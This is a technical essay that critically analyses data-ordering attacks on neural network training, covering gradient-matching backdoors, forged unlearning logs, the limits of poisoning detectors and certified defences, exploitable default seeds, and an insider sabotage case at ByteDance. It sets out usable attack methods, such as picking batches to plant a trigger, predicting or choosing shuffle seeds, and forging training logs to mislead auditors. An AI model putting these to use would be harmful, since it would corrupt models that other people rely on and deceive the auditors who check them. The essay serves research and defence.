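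The paper gives three different accounts of the attack's length. According to the main text, Shumailov and colleagues injected up to 20 hostile batches per 50,000 ordinary examples for 10 epochs, and then 80 more, for a total of up to 280. The results table's caption describes 10 epochs of normal training followed by 10 hostile batches, while the appendix plots show 10 epochs followed by 90.

Hostile batches are a small share of training on any of these accounts. Ten epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 32 take 15,630 updates, so 10 hostile batches add 0.06% and 280 add 1.8%. Shumailov and colleagues also remark that most models needed only three to five hostile batches. But an attacker who has to control 280 batches spread over 10 epochs needs access for much longer than one who has to control 10 at the end.

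In all three accounts, training ends with hostile batches. Neither the table nor the plots show whether the trigger still works after further clean training, so we don't know how long it would last. Ordinary updates can quickly undo a recent shift in a model's parameters, as the one-parameter model and the fairness experiments showed. But ordinary images don't contain the flag, so training on them might not change the network's response to it much. Training for one more clean epoch and testing the trigger every hundred batches or so would have answered the question.

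An order-only version of the attack may be possible if the last few batches are enough. Ten batches of 32 use 320 of the 50,000 images. An attacker could hold back 320 suitable images and deliver them at the end of the final epoch, as long as none appeared twice. The attacker would have to choose these images before knowing the parameters at which their gradients will be computed, though a white-box attacker could simulate the rest of the epoch in advance. Shumailov and colleagues tested only batches added to ordinary training, so the order-only version remains a conjecture.

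### A simpler explanation for the flag

A network has to label even a picture unlike its training data, and a few batches rich in one class might be enough to change the label it chooses. The flag trigger alters pictures heavily, so it may work partly by making them unfamiliar. Shumailov and colleagues come close to this explanation when they describe their method as controlling the network's decision "when it makes a mistake", on data far from the training distribution.

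An attacker choosing from 300 random batches can find a batch with a considerable bias towards a single class. With ten equally common classes, a batch of 32 contains 3.2 pictures of the target class on average, but the richest of 300 batches typically contains nine, or 28%. With batches of 128, the richest typically contains about 23, or 18%. If gradient matching mostly selects batches rich in the target class, its effect should weaken as batches grow, as it did in the white-box attacks.

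This explanation would also account for the many unwanted errors, since the flag would cause errors whatever the attacker did. If it is right, the attack is less of a true backdoor, in which the network learns to recognise a specific pattern.

The experiments don't establish how much matching the malicious gradient contributes to the attack. A useful control would train the network on batches equally rich in the target class but chosen without reference to any trigger. If the flag trigger then worked just as well, gradient matching would have contributed little. Another control would test the attacked network on a different, equally disruptive pattern. The table's only row for ordinary training is not labeled with the trigger used, so it can't show how much each pattern confuses an unattacked network.

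### Whether genuine examples can imitate any update

Beyond the working flag trigger, Shumailov and colleagues claim that an attacker can "introduce arbitrary behaviors into any models learned with stochastic gradient descent" if the gradients meet one condition. An appendix supports this claim with a formula for the number of random batches the attacker must draw.

Take a network with one parameter. If the batches are large, their gradients roughly follow a normal distribution. Let *d* be the distance from the mean of that distribution to the malicious gradient, and τ the error the attacker will accept, both measured in standard deviations of the batch gradient. One draw succeeds with probability

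$$q = \Phi(d+\tau) - \Phi(d-\tau)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. All *n* draws fail with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure rate *p* and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{\ln p}{\ln(1-q)}$$

For a 95% chance of success and a tolerance of a tenth of a standard deviation, the formula gives these numbers:

| Distance from the mean (standard deviations) | Random batches needed |
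|---|---|
| 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 275 |
| 3 | 3,330 |
| 4 | 109,000 |

The appendix also gives an approximation for small tolerances, which changes the results only slightly, to 276 draws at two standard deviations and about 3,400 at three. The 300 draws used in the experiments would therefore be enough for targets up to about two standard deviations away, but would succeed 24% of the time at three.

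Larger batches make the attack harder because averaging more examples brings the batch gradients closer together. A malicious gradient two standard deviations from the mean for batches of 32 is four away for batches of 128. With the same absolute tolerance, the attacker needs about 51,000 draws instead of 275. This offers another reason the white-box triggers weakened as batches grew.

Even in one dimension, the formula underestimates how many draws distant targets need. It assumes a normal distribution, which has no outer limit, although an average of genuine gradients is bounded. For the fake target of +5 and batches of four, the malicious gradient is 10 standard deviations from the mean, and the formula gives about 10²³ draws when no number of draws would be enough.

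### Millions of parameters

The extension to several parameters has a more serious flaw. Shumailov and colleagues first change coordinates so that the gradient components become independent. For *k* components, with $q_i$ the chance that one draw matches component *i*, their sufficient number of draws is

$$n = \max_i \frac{\ln\left(1-(1-p)^{1/k}\right)}{\ln(1-q_i)}$$

This is enough draws for each component to match in at least one batch, but not necessarily for all of them to match in the same batch. The attacker can send only one batch per update.

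Suppose the malicious gradient is (1, 1) and the attacker has found batches with gradients (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Some batch matches each component perfectly, yet neither batch is any use, because each is at right angles to the target. For one batch to match every component, the number of draws has to be

$$n = \frac{\ln p}{\ln(1-q_1q_2\cdots q_k)}$$

The difference is enormous. This table uses the same tolerance for each component and the easiest possible target, one at the mean:

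| Components | Draws according to the appendix | Draws needed for one batch to match all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 44 | 471 |
| 10 | 64 | 290 billion |

So the number in the appendix isn't an upper bound on the attacker's work, despite its heading. Searching longer wouldn't help much either. An attacker could draw about 10¹¹⁵ different batches of 32 from 50,000 examples. If the components varied independently, an attacker who searched every batch could expect to match only about 105 components at once, while VGG-16 has millions of parameters.

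The claim requires the gradients' covariance matrix to be non-singular, meaning that the gradients vary at least a little in every direction. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues where this condition fails, every available gradient has the form (*x*, 2*x*), so the attacker can't reach (1, 1). They say the attacker can get no closer than a distance of 0.5, though (0.6, 1.2) is 0.45 away.

They then assume that the condition holds, but it can't hold for their image networks. The gradients of 50,000 examples can differ from their mean in at most 49,999 independent directions, and even LeNet-5, the smallest image network in the experiments, has about 60,000 parameters. In the remaining directions, the gradient component is the same whichever genuine examples are in the batch.

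Genuine examples therefore cannot reproduce every possible update in networks of this kind, but the experiments support the narrower claim that they can imitate some malicious updates well enough to have an effect.

### Why a poor match can be enough

An attacker doesn't need to reproduce the malicious update. It is enough to lower the loss on the malicious examples. Write $g^*$ for the malicious gradient and $g$ for the gradient of the genuine batch. A small step on the genuine batch changes the loss on the malicious examples by approximately

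$$-\eta\, g^*\cdot g$$

so any batch with a positive overlap $g^*\cdot g$ helps the attacker. Two gradients with millions of components can overlap usefully even if hardly any component matches.

The selection rule favours such batches. The squared distance that the attacker minimises is

$$\|g-g^*\|^2 = \|g\|^2 - 2\,g^*\cdot g + \|g^*\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the attacker looks for a large overlap, with a penalty for candidates whose own gradients are long. The malicious gradient is likely to be much longer than the genuine ones when the network already fits its training data and assigns very low probability to the false labels. In that case, the choice depends mostly on overlap.

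The measured errors suggest that the matches were poor. Shumailov and colleagues plot the error for the flag trigger at batch size 32 over about 700 random draws, on a normalised scale that runs from 1 down to 0.75. Most of the improvement came in the first hundred draws, and roughly three quarters of the error or more remained at the end.

An error of 0.75 can be good enough if the scale measures error relative to the length of the malicious gradient. The clean batch's gradient then has a component in the malicious direction at least a quarter as long as the malicious gradient, so four such batches would lower the loss on triggered images about as much as one malicious batch. But the appendix doesn't define the scale. If 1 stands for the error of the first draw, there is no such guarantee.

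Repeating the attack over several batches also helps. The attacker recomputes the malicious gradient after each update, so the useful part of every step points in roughly the same direction, while the errors vary from batch to batch and partly cancel. This fits Shumailov and colleagues' observation that the network still learns the planted behaviour over a few batches even if individual matches are wrong.

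Partial matching works better for some behaviours than others. The same search that made the flag effective reached at most 34% with the white lines, although both triggers altered the same share of the picture. An attacker who can choose the trigger can try several and keep one that genuine batches happen to push the model towards, but an attacker who needs a particular, inconspicuous trigger can't.

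### Forging a record of the training data

Because different examples can produce nearly the same update, it is also possible to leave a model unchanged and alter only the account of its training. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call this forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Shumailov is a co-author, and they credit the data-ordering paper for the search method.

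Machine unlearning is the removal of a person's data from a trained model, for instance after a legal request. A model's owner might try to prove compliance with a log that lists the saved parameters at each step and the batch that led to the next one. An auditor can repeat a step and check that the result agrees with the log. A dishonest owner can leave the model unchanged and, in the log, replace every batch that contains the person's record with one that doesn't but produces almost the same update.

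Thudi and colleagues tested this on a LeNet-5 trained on MNIST at a learning rate of 0.01. They drew random batches without the unwanted record and kept the one whose update came closest to the logged parameters. With batches of 1,000, the distance was about 10⁻⁶. When they restricted the search to 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the training set, the distance was still below 10⁻⁴. Swapping individual examples afterwards improved the match only slightly.

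Larger batches made forging much easier but weakened the white-box triggers, because the two attacks have different targets. A forger imitates the gradient of an honest batch, and as batches grow, the gradients of all honest batches approach the same average. For a trigger, the attacker has to imitate a malicious gradient that differs from that average, so larger batches of clean examples match it less closely.

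Thudi and colleagues prove a version of this. If σ² is the variance of single-example updates, summed over all parameters, then a batch of *b* examples has variance σ²/*b*. The chance that its update is more than ε from the mean is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

and two batches that are both within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other. With large enough batches, almost any batch can replace any other.

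The theorem covers every step of every log the dataset could have produced, so its guarantee holds only for extremely large batches. Even if each step has a 99.9% chance of success, a single log of 1,000 independent steps has only a 37% chance of succeeding at every step. The theorem therefore describes what happens in the limit and doesn't provide a practical method.

An error of 10⁻⁶ is also less impressive than it looks, because an arbitrary swap of examples can produce one that small without a search. Replacing one example in a batch of 1,000 changes the update by the difference between the two examples' gradients, multiplied by the learning rate and divided by 1,000. At a learning rate of 0.01, gradients that differ by 0.1 change the update by 10⁻⁶.

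The auditor needs to know how that error compares with the differences from honest recomputation. Thudi and colleagues do not set a threshold. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured those differences for fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks on tabular, image and text data in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024).

Honest recomputation isn't exact because computers round numbers, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ in the last digits from *a* + (*b* + *c*). Software that picks the fastest routine for the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Suliman and colleagues argue that an informed auditor would tolerate differences only up to this size. Existing forging attacks often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, so the auditor could detect them.

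They also asked whether an exact forgery could exist. For fully connected networks, infinitely many batches may produce the same gradient if pixels and labels can take any values. Finding one with valid pixel values and labels is much harder, and they conjectured that it may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression. The data-ordering attacker has even fewer options, because the examples must already be in the dataset.

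The forging results undermine the claim that a batch of genuine examples can be chosen to have an effect indistinguishable from that of a malicious batch. They don't rule out the weaker claim that gradient-matching backdoors work, because a hostile batch only has to push the network in a direction that helps the attacker, while a forged batch has to match the log to within rounding error.

*zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for proving that a model's owner has unlearned data, proposes defences against two forging methods: random sampling controlled by the adversary, and replacement of each deleted example with its nearest neighbour in the same class. It allows the forged batch to differ in size from the original, which gives the forger more options. Its formal definition requires the difference between the gradients to be smaller than every positive number, which taken literally means zero,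 although the accompanying text describes only similar updates. Under the literal definition, a forger would have to match the gradients exactly, which Suliman and colleagues suspect is infeasible.

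## Why inspecting the dataset does not reveal the attack

Most defences against corrupted training data work by detecting bad examples, and an order-only attack doesn't add any. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts poisoning attacks by whether they change the labels, the inputs or both. An order-only attack changes neither, so inspecting the dataset alone gives the same result with or without the attack.

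### A set and a sequence

The argument has three steps:

1. The check's output depends only on which examples and labels are in the dataset and how often each occurs.
2. An order-only attack leaves all of this unchanged.
3. The output is therefore the same whether or not the attack took place.

In the one-parameter example, such a check would find a hundred targets of +1 and a hundred of −1. The two kinds are balanced and nothing is missing, but θ would still end the sorted epoch near −1.

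The check can still flag examples, but its result carries no information about their order. An outlier filter that wrongly flags 40 unusual photographs before the attack will flag the same 40 afterward.

A check of the stored files would miss both reordering and batch replacement. A check of the batches that reach the network could reveal replacement, because some examples arrive too often and others not at all. Shumailov and colleagues accordingly claim that the attacker uses the whole dataset without repeats in only some of their variants. A check that relies on a network trained during the attack could also reveal the attack, since the order of the data affects that network.

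### Hashes and provenance records

A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file changes it. A provenance record lists where an example came from and who labelled it. Checking these can expose a forged or altered file, but an order-only attacker delivers genuine files, so the hashes match and the provenance records are accurate, even if every example is hashed as it arrives.

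A single hash of a whole archive depends on how the files are arranged inside it, so it would expose an attacker who rearranged the archive. But the attacker that Shumailov and colleagues describe can reorder the files after they leave storage, when a normal training program shuffles them anyway.

### Outlier and label-error filters

An outlier filter flags examples that are far from the rest of their class, and a label-error filter flags labels that seem wrong. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a dataset-level defence based on deep k-nearest neighbours, which compares an example's label with the labels of the most similar examples. In a genuine dataset, such filters can find only naturally occurring unusual examples and accidental labelling errors.

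A filter that looks for mislabeled data can mislead the victim if it takes its scores from the attacked network. A network reduced to guessing gives many correctly labeled images a high loss. If the filter treats high loss as a sign of a wrong label, it could discard good data, and the victim might blame the dataset for a fault in the batching.

Some older defences measure how each data point affects the classifier's performance. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) notes that this requires extensive retraining. If the attacker also controls the data order in those retraining runs, the measurements will mix the effects of the data point and the order.

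### Looking for poisoned examples inside the network

Two well-known methods use the trained network to find poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker adds a sticker to pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs. The network gives these pictures the same label as real speed-limit signs but for a different reason, so its internal signals may differ between the two groups.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for this difference as follows:

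1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, take the network's internal representation of every example (a list of numbers) and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most, and score each example by its squared component in that direction.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples from every class and train again from new random weights.

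On CIFAR-10, as few as 250 poisoned images made a network misclassify more than 90% of test images with the trigger. Removing the high-scoring images and retraining brought the error rate on triggered images to within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

The theory behind the method requires a group of poisoned examples. Let ε be the poisoned fraction of a class, and suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned representations have a variance above σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if the distance between their averages is at least

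$$\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$$

When 5% of the data is poisoned, the required distance is about 11σ. This distance grows without limit as the poisoned fraction ε approaches zero, and at zero there is no poisoned group to separate.

That is the situation with a gradient-matching backdoor, because the pictures with the trigger never reach the victim.

The method removes 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned examples from every class, whether or not the class contains any. A victim who suspected 250 would discard 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 genuine images in total. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes a version that flags only examples scoring well above the class average, but a clean class can contain outliers too.

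The pictures in the attacker's batches might stand out because the network trained on them last. Finding them would be a useful clue, but removing them would help little because the attacker could choose others for the next run.

If the victim removes pictures from the dataset and retrains, the retraining could help more than the removal. A network retrained without the attacker's ordering should not learn the planted response, whichever pictures the victim removed. The victim might then wrongly conclude that those pictures were poisoned. If the attacker still controls the batches, the new network is as vulnerable as the first.

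Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, takes the signals from the last hidden layer and splits each class into two clusters. The clustering algorithm always returns two, so Chen and colleagues propose three ways to judge them:

- Relative size. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, so a small cluster is suspicious.
- Silhouette score. This measures how well two clusters fit the data. A high score suggests poison.
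- Reclassification. The victim trains a new network without one of the clusters and checks whether it gives the removed examples their original labels.

After an order-only attack, the reclassification test should correctly identify the examples as genuine if the new network is trained on them in an order that has not been manipulated. This result would not show whether the original model had been attacked. If a manipulated order also ruined the new network, the test could wrongly flag genuine examples as poisoned.

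Neither method was designed to stop this attacker. Tran and colleagues assume that the adversary does not train the model, and Chen and colleagues assume that the adversary cannot manipulate the training process.

### Certificates that assume a fixed order

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a prediction. Size is usually measured by how much data the attack alters. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) counts inserted and removed examples, while *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) adds up the changes to all the images. An attack that only reorders the data has size zero by both measures.

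A guarantee against 500 altered images covers an attack that alters no images only if the same data always lead to the same prediction. An attacker who controls the order of the data can break that assumption.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) state openly in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* that they assume the attacker may know the order of the training data but can't change it. They write the attacker's possible changes, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst permitted attack and proves that no other is worse. Each altered example must keep its original's place in the batches, and the guarantee applies only to one random seed.

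In the one-parameter model, a certificate that bounds the effect of altering targets does not bound the effect of reordering them. Suppose the 200 targets alternate between +1 and −1, so that θ ends at −0.05. If an attacker may switch one target to the other value, θ must end between −0.23 and 0.15, and an exact certificate would correctly give these limits. But sorting the same targets, with the +1s first, takes θ to −0.99995 without altering any of them. An attacker who could only switch targets would have to switch the last eleven +1 targets to reach −0.91.

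Sosnin and colleagues note that several earlier certificates rest on the same assumptions. One comes from *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024). Its method follows the training run batch by batch and calculates a range that must contain each parameter, given the changes the attacker could have made so far. The range is valid for the planned sequence of batches, but a different sequence could move a parameter outside it.

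A certificate could cover reordering by treating each moved example as if it had been replaced by the one that took its place. But a reordering attack moves almost every example, so the certificate would have to let the attacker replace nearly the whole dataset, and it probably couldn't guarantee anything useful. The calculation would also be very hard. For a single linear layer trained on 100 examples, the 2026 method could prove within an hour which label changes were worst only if the attacker changed fewer than six labels.

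Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, compare datasets position by position, so swapping two different examples counts as two corruptions. Their guarantee could therefore cover a small rearrangement of the stored list. It doesn't cover an attacker who controls the shuffle during training, because they average over the learning algorithm's randomness on the assumption that no one has tampered with it. Their defence also trains on randomly chosen subsets with added noise, and the proof depends on those random choices, so an attacker who picked the subsets would undermine it without corrupting any examples.

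### A certificate that covers some reordering

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a guarantee that extends to changes of order, within limits. They divide the training set into groups, train a separate classifier on each and combine the classifiers' predictions by vote. They assign each example to a group by its hash (for images, the sum of the pixel values), so reordering the dataset can't move an example to another group.

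Inserting or removing an image affects only one group, and so only one vote. If 40 of 60 classifiers vote for "cat" and 20 for "dog", an attacker who changes nine votes still leaves "cat" ahead by 31 to 29. The guarantee covered at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against up to nine insertions or removals, and at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500.

Levine and Feizi's proof requires each classifier to depend only on which examples are in its group, so they sort every group by pixel values before training and fix the random seed. If an attacker rearranges the dataset before this step, the sort undoes the change. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who controls the batches after the sort or who can change the seed.

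Levine and Feizi's voting argument can be extended slightly. Suppose a different machine trains each classifier and the attacker controls the data order on only nine machines. At most nine votes can change, so "cat" still wins. This protection disappears if all 60 machines run the same compromised data-loading software.

### Accuracy on held-out examples

Tests of the finished model can in principle detect an attack that uses clean data, because they don't depend on finding a bad training example. The simplest test, measuring accuracy on held-out examples, would easily catch the reshuffling attack on CIFAR-10, which kept the network's accuracy near chance for most of the run. But it wouldn't reveal the cause, and a victim who then inspected the dataset would find nothing wrong.

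Reordering with replayed batches is harder to recognise because the model's high training accuracy and lower test accuracy look like ordinary overfitting. A victim with no unattacked run for comparison might accept the result or spend time adjusting the network.

The backdoor attacks are quieter still. This table gives the accuracy of Shumailov and colleagues' VGG-16 networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, in per cent, with the standard deviation across target classes:

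| Batch size | Ordinary training | Flag, white-box | Flag, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 79.6 ± 1.5 | 78.5 ± 1.0 | 80.2 ± 1.9 |
| 64 | 81.3 ± 2.0 | 83.0 ± 0.7 | 83.4 ± 0.9 |
| 128 | 81.7 ± 1.2 | 82.3 ± 1.5 | 81.5 ± 1.9 |

The attacked networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones in four of the six comparisons, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

A shift in errors from one group of people to another can be just as hard to notice. The victim can detect it by measuring accuracy separately for each group. But ordinary random shuffles also change the accuracy gap between groups, so a single large gap would not prove an attack.

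### Searching for a trigger

A trigger-reconstruction test checks the network directly for a hidden response. For each class, it searches for a small pattern that makes the network assign most images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the network may contain a backdoor. The test needs the network and some ordinary images, but no poisoned ones.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest evidence on how backdoor scanners perform without poisoned data. The researchers searched 56 downloaded, normally trained models for what they call natural backdoors, patterns that work like planted triggers although nobody planted them. They found 315, with at least one in every model. In one VGG-16, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.8% of 50,000 test images to a single class. Scanners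 designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the natural ones.

A scanner can find a trigger that no training example contains, though existing scanners missed most of the ones that Tao and colleagues found. A positive result is weak evidence of an attack, because models trained without an attack had such triggers too. Tao and colleagues attribute these natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the dataset. To show that the order caused a backdoor, an investigator would have to train other networks on the same data in orders that no attacker chose, and show that they respond to its trigger much less.

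The flag trigger might be especially hard to reconstruct because it is so large. A search that prefers small patterns could settle on a natural backdoor and never find the flag. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that needs no reconstruction. It feeds a set of specially designed patterns to the network and uses the outputs to predict whether the network has a backdoor. This method might also miss a backdoor planted through data ordering if the network's outputs differ from those of conventionally poisoned networks.

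Apparently no one has published a test of any of these tools on a backdoor planted through data order. Shumailov and colleagues base their claim of stealth on how the attack works, and their main experiments measure accuracy and trigger success but not detection. A fair test would use the same flag trigger on networks trained honestly, networks trained on doctored images and networks attacked through batch selection. It would need to count false alarms on the honestly trained networks as well as detections on the others.

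## Who could control the order in a real training pipeline

An attacker who wants to control the order needs access to some part of the system that carries examples from storage to the model. Shumailov and colleagues name five possible places for the attack code: the operating system, the disk, the sampling software, the distributed storage manager and the code that fetches data ahead of time. They add that for large models, different parties may control these components. Most of these positions would also let the attacker alter the data. The disk is a poor place for the published black-box attack.

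### From storage to update

A typical training program starts from an index, a numbered list of the examples. Before each epoch, a sampler shuffles the numbers using a pseudorandom number generator. Worker processes take the numbers in turn, fetch the matching files, decode and crop the images, and queue finished batches for the training loop. If training runs on several machines, a coordinator divides the numbers among them.

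| Position | What passes through it | Control over order | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage service, file system or disk | Requests and raw files | All three variants, by returning a different example from the one requested | Can alter data |
| Index | The list of examples | Can repeat or omit entries, but rearranging them is useful only if the attacker can predict the shuffle or there is none | Can often alter labels |
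| Sampler | Example numbers | All three variants | None through the numbers alone |
| Seed | One number | Can pick one of the shuffles that the generator can produce | Often sets the initial weights too |
| Prefetching workers | Decoded examples and labels | All three variants | Can alter data |
| Distributed coordinator | Example numbers for each machine | All three variants | None through the numbers alone |
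| Training loop | Batches, losses and parameters | All three variants | Can alter data and weights |

An attacker in the storage system has to keep each example with its label when swapping examples. This is easy if each file contains both the example and its label. If the labels are in a separate table, returning a picture of a dog when the pipeline requests a cat gives the network a dog labelled "cat". This is label poisoning rather than reordering, so the attacker would have to swap only pictures of the same class or change the table to match.

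The chip that runs a disk is also far too weak to train the surrogate model that the black-box attacker trains alongside the real one, so the data would have to go to another computer. A training program may read each file from the disk only once and then keep the data in memory. This is easy with CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images take up about 154 megabytes uncompressed. In that case, the attacker would lose control before the second epoch, when the black-box attack begins.

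Prefetching workers handle complete examples, but an attacker who can only rearrange their queue has access to few batches at once. By default, each PyTorch worker prefetches two batches, so four workers hold eight. In the one-parameter example, with one target per batch, an attacker who held back eight −1 targets until the end would leave θ at about −0.55 on average, whereas sorting the whole epoch would bring it almost to −1.

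An attacker who controls only one machine in a distributed run has even less influence, because the program averages the gradients from all the machines before each update. If one machine of eight ends the epoch with only −1 targets while the other seven have a balanced mixture, θ ends near −0.125.

### Why an attacker would choose order

An attacker who controls the training loop can set the parameters to any values, and one who controls the workers can add a trigger to the images. Both methods are more reliable than choosing the data order, and Shumailov and colleagues produced a stronger backdoor with altered images than with clean ones.

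Controlling the order makes the most sense when an attacker can't control anything else. Suppose a hospital signs each scan together with its diagnosis, then uploads the records to a storage company. An attacker at the company can't change a record without invalidating its signature. But if the signature doesn't cover the record's place in the index, the attacker can return record 90 when the training program requests record 12, and the signature will still be valid.

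The sampler and the coordinator pass on only numbers, and an attacker who can edit just a saved list of numbers or a configuration file controls the order and nothing else. But code inserted into the sampler normally runs with all the permissions of the training program, so it could do more than change the order. Python also lets one piece of code replace another's functions while the program is running. RNGGuard, the defence that Prabhu and colleagues propose, relies on this ability, and an attacker could use it too.

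Someone with these wider powers might still prefer to manipulate the order of the data to avoid leaving evidence. A bad sequence may leave no trace once training ends, while a doctored image can stay on disk for an investigator to find. A changed seed is also easier to explain as an innocent edit than code that draws flags on pictures. However, reordering has a weaker and less predictable effect, so it makes sense mainly when the victim inspects data and weights closely but gives little attention to sampling.

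### Default seeds in common frameworks

Prabhu and colleagues examined how widely used machine-learning software generates random numbers and where the seeds come from when the user doesn't set one. These are their findings for the main frameworks and for NumPy, a library for numerical computing:

| Software | Default generator | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | MT19937 on ordinary processors, Philox on graphics processors | Randomness from the operating system, with an exception on Windows |
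| TensorFlow | Philox | Randomness from the operating system |
| JAX | ThreeFry | None; the user must supply one |
| Keras | That of the framework underneath | The fixed string "global_seed" |
| TF.Keras, the TensorFlow version of Keras | TensorFlow's | A random whole number from 1 to 10⁹ |
| NumPy | PCG64 | Randomness from the operating system |

Seeds from the operating system are hard to guess because it collects unpredictable physical events, such as the timing of keystrokes. System time is much easier to guess. According to the study's text, PyTorch uses it only on 32-bit Windows, but the study's table lists system time and the process number for Windows in general.

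A fixed string would be the worst default seed, because anyone could look it up. But the Keras finding needs confirming. Generators normally take a number as their seed, and the study doesn't explain how Keras turns the string into one. The string might instead be the name under which Keras stores its seed. Running the same program twice in fresh sessions without setting a seed would settle this, because a fixed seed would give identical shuffles.

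A seed drawn from a billion possibilities is not safe if the attacker can observe part of the shuffle. At 10 microseconds per guess, one processor could test every seed in under three hours. Seeds taken from a clock can be even weaker. Prabhu and colleagues calculate that if the clock counts microseconds, an attacker who knows the time to within ten seconds has only about ten million candidates to test (about 23 bits). Their example concerns the noise that protects privacy in TensorFlow Federated, a system for training on data spread across many users, but the same calculation applies to a shuffle.

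They sort attacks on randomness by target:

- Seed source. The attacker exploits a constant, clock-based or narrowly chosen seed, or replaces the seed.
- Dependencies. The attacker exploits or corrupts a library that the framework relies on for its random numbers, such as NumPy.
- Framework. The attacker changes the framework itself, including functions that use random numbers for other purposes.

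Attacks on the second and third targets can serve any of the goals they list: performance, privacy, fairness, integrity (which includes backdoors) and robustness. For attacks on the seed source, they list only the first three. This fits what is known about data order, because planting a trigger requires batches chosen to match a particular gradient, and an attacker who controls only the seed gets random batches. They consider attacks on the framework the most powerful but the least covert.

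The taxonomy shows where an attacker could intervene. Prabhu and colleagues implemented an attack that changed how a network's initial weights were drawn, but they didn't test whether an attacker could do harm by controlling the data order.

### Knowing a seed and setting one

An attacker who learns the seed, the number of examples and the code can predict the order, even if they can't change the generator's output. A shuffle rearranges positions in a list regardless of what the list contains, so an attacker who can also rearrange the stored list can cancel the shuffle.

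Suppose the program will deliver positions 3, 1, 4 and 2, in that order, and the attacker wants the network to receive A, B, C and D. Storing the examples as B, D, A, C produces this sequence. Rearranging the files therefore gives the attacker full control of the order without changing any example, any label, the code or the seed. If the shuffle were secret, rearranging them would have no predictable effect.

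If the program makes a new shuffle each epoch, the attacker can control the order in only one of them, because a list prepared for one shuffle comes out in a practically random order under the others. The attacker would do best to prepare the list for the last epoch. In Ganesh and colleagues' experiments, skewing the order in that epoch alone was enough to make a classifier less fair. If a programming error repeats the same shuffle every epoch, the attacker controls the order in all of them.

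Some seeds are public by default. PyTorch's standard sampler for training on several machines seeds each shuffle with the epoch number plus a base seed, which is 0 unless the user changes it. With that default, anyone who knows the dataset's size and the software version can work out every shuffle in advance.

An attacker who can set the seed can try many seeds and keep the best. In the one-parameter example with 200 targets, random shuffles leave θ with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The highest value of θ from a thousand shuffles would typically be about 0.65, and the highest from a million about 0.85. That is close to the sorted result, but only because so few of the targets have much effect on θ.

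Real batches are harder to influence this way. With ten equally common classes, the chance that a random batch of 32 contains only one class is about 1 in 10³¹, so trying seeds will never produce the sorted batches that stopped image networks from learning. Accuracy is probably a poor target for this attacker, because sorting freshly made random batches lowered the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks by about a percentage point or less.

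Fairness is a more promising target, since the gap between groups varied widely from one ordinary random shuffle to another. If the seed affects only the shuffle, the attacker can run the generator forward to get the last epoch's order without training, then train a finished network for one epoch in that order. Testing a thousand seeds would take a thousand epochs, about as many as three or four of Ganesh and colleagues' 300-epoch runs. This would work only if the attacker's test network responded to the order as the victim's does, which Ganesh and colleagues' experiments with shared batches suggest it might.

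### The ByteDance case

An incident at ByteDance shows that an insider can disrupt model training, though it is not a confirmed data-ordering attack. The company dismissed an intern over the incident in August 2024 and confirmed it that October.

ByteDance said in a statement that the intern worked on the team that develops its advertising technology, and denied that the episode had affected commercial projects, online operations or large language models, the South China Morning Post reported. Some accounts made the damage sound much greater. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) included a figure of $10 million in its headline. ByteDance called online claims of losses in the tens of millions of dollars exaggerated but gave no figure of its own, according to Lv in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*.

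The company then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). It alleged that he had tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources, according to TechNode (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) describes the suit as alleging an attack on the infrastructure for training large language models, which is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier statement.

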